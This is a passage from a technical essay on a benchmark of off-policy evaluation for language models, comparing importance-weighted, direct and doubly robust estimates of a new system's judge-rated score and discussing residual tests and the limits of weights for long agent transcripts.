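The ordering results also fit this explanation. Five systems form ten pairs, four of which include the unhelpful one. An estimator that always ranked that system last and guessed the order of the other six pairs would be right 70% of the time. The stabilised weights were right only 47% of the time, so they evidently didn't identify the unhelpful system reliably. Their error was also small, as expected if they carried over the old score, because the three systems used to calculate that error probably scored close to the old model.

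Nearly constant weights should give narrow intervals, but the intervals for stabilised weights did about ten times worse than the direct estimate's on a measure that combines width and misses. Their coverage of 99.1% suggests that they were very wide, so something else must have entered the variance calculation. Comparing each weighted estimate with the old model's own score would show whether the weights had any effect.

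An evaluator could have detected the problem without GPT-5's scores. The judge rated every system's responses, so the weighted average of its scores for the old responses should have matched its average score for the new ones. For the unhelpful system, a large gap would have shown that the weights were wrong.

The direct and doubly robust estimates nearly tied, but that is also weak evidence about double robustness. In this benchmark, the correction compared the calibration curve fitted to all the GPT-5 scores with a curve fitted without one part of them, rather than comparing predictions with labels. The two curves are usually close, so stabilised weights gave almost no correction, while a few huge raw weights magnified the small differences and lowered accuracy to 78.3%. Corrections based on actual residuals could behave quite differently.

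### What the benchmark leaves open

GPT-5 provided the ratings in place of people, so the results don't show how accurately any method predicts human ratings. The judge came from the same developer as GPT-5, and any preferences the two models shared would have made the direct estimate look more accurate. Ratings from different people might also vary more than repeated GPT-5 scores, which would make every method less precise.

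The weights came from token probabilities, which the evaluator then smoothed using a single judge's score. The benchmark therefore didn't test weights from a classifier on embeddings or on a list of features. Xiang and colleagues did use embeddings, and on Chatbot Arena they used people's votes, but they tested only four targets.

The direct estimate also used more information in this comparison, because it drew on each system's fresh responses, while the weighted estimate used only the old responses and their probabilities. The result is still a fair warning for evaluators, who usually have fresh responses and can easily compute the direct estimate. But a classifier would use the fresh responses too, so the gap of 47 percentage points may not apply to it.

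A direct estimate needs its own test, because a judge can make different mistakes on a new system. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting about 50 to 200 labels for each new system and checking whether the average residual is zero. Three of their systems passed this test, but the calibrated judge overestimated the unhelpful system's score by 0.31. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own solutions by 0.065. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels would almost always detect the larger error but would miss the smaller one more than a third of the time.

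The 16,250 runs reused the same 25,000 or so responses, so they provide evidence about only four changes of model. The models in these benchmarks also date from 2024 or earlier, so an evaluator can't assume the same errors apply to a successor from 2026.

These tests also don't cover long transcripts of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Landesberg and Narayan list agents as a topic for future work. Tool responses cancel out of the density ratio if the old and new agents use the same tools, but the agent's own text does not. If the two agents differ by 0.1 nats per token, 5,000 tokens of their own text give a divergence of 500 nats, which makes weights on the full transcript useless. An evaluator would have to summarise each transcript, for example by whether the task succeeded, how many steps it took and which tools the agent used, then compute weights from the summaries and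 test them on agents that people have already rated.
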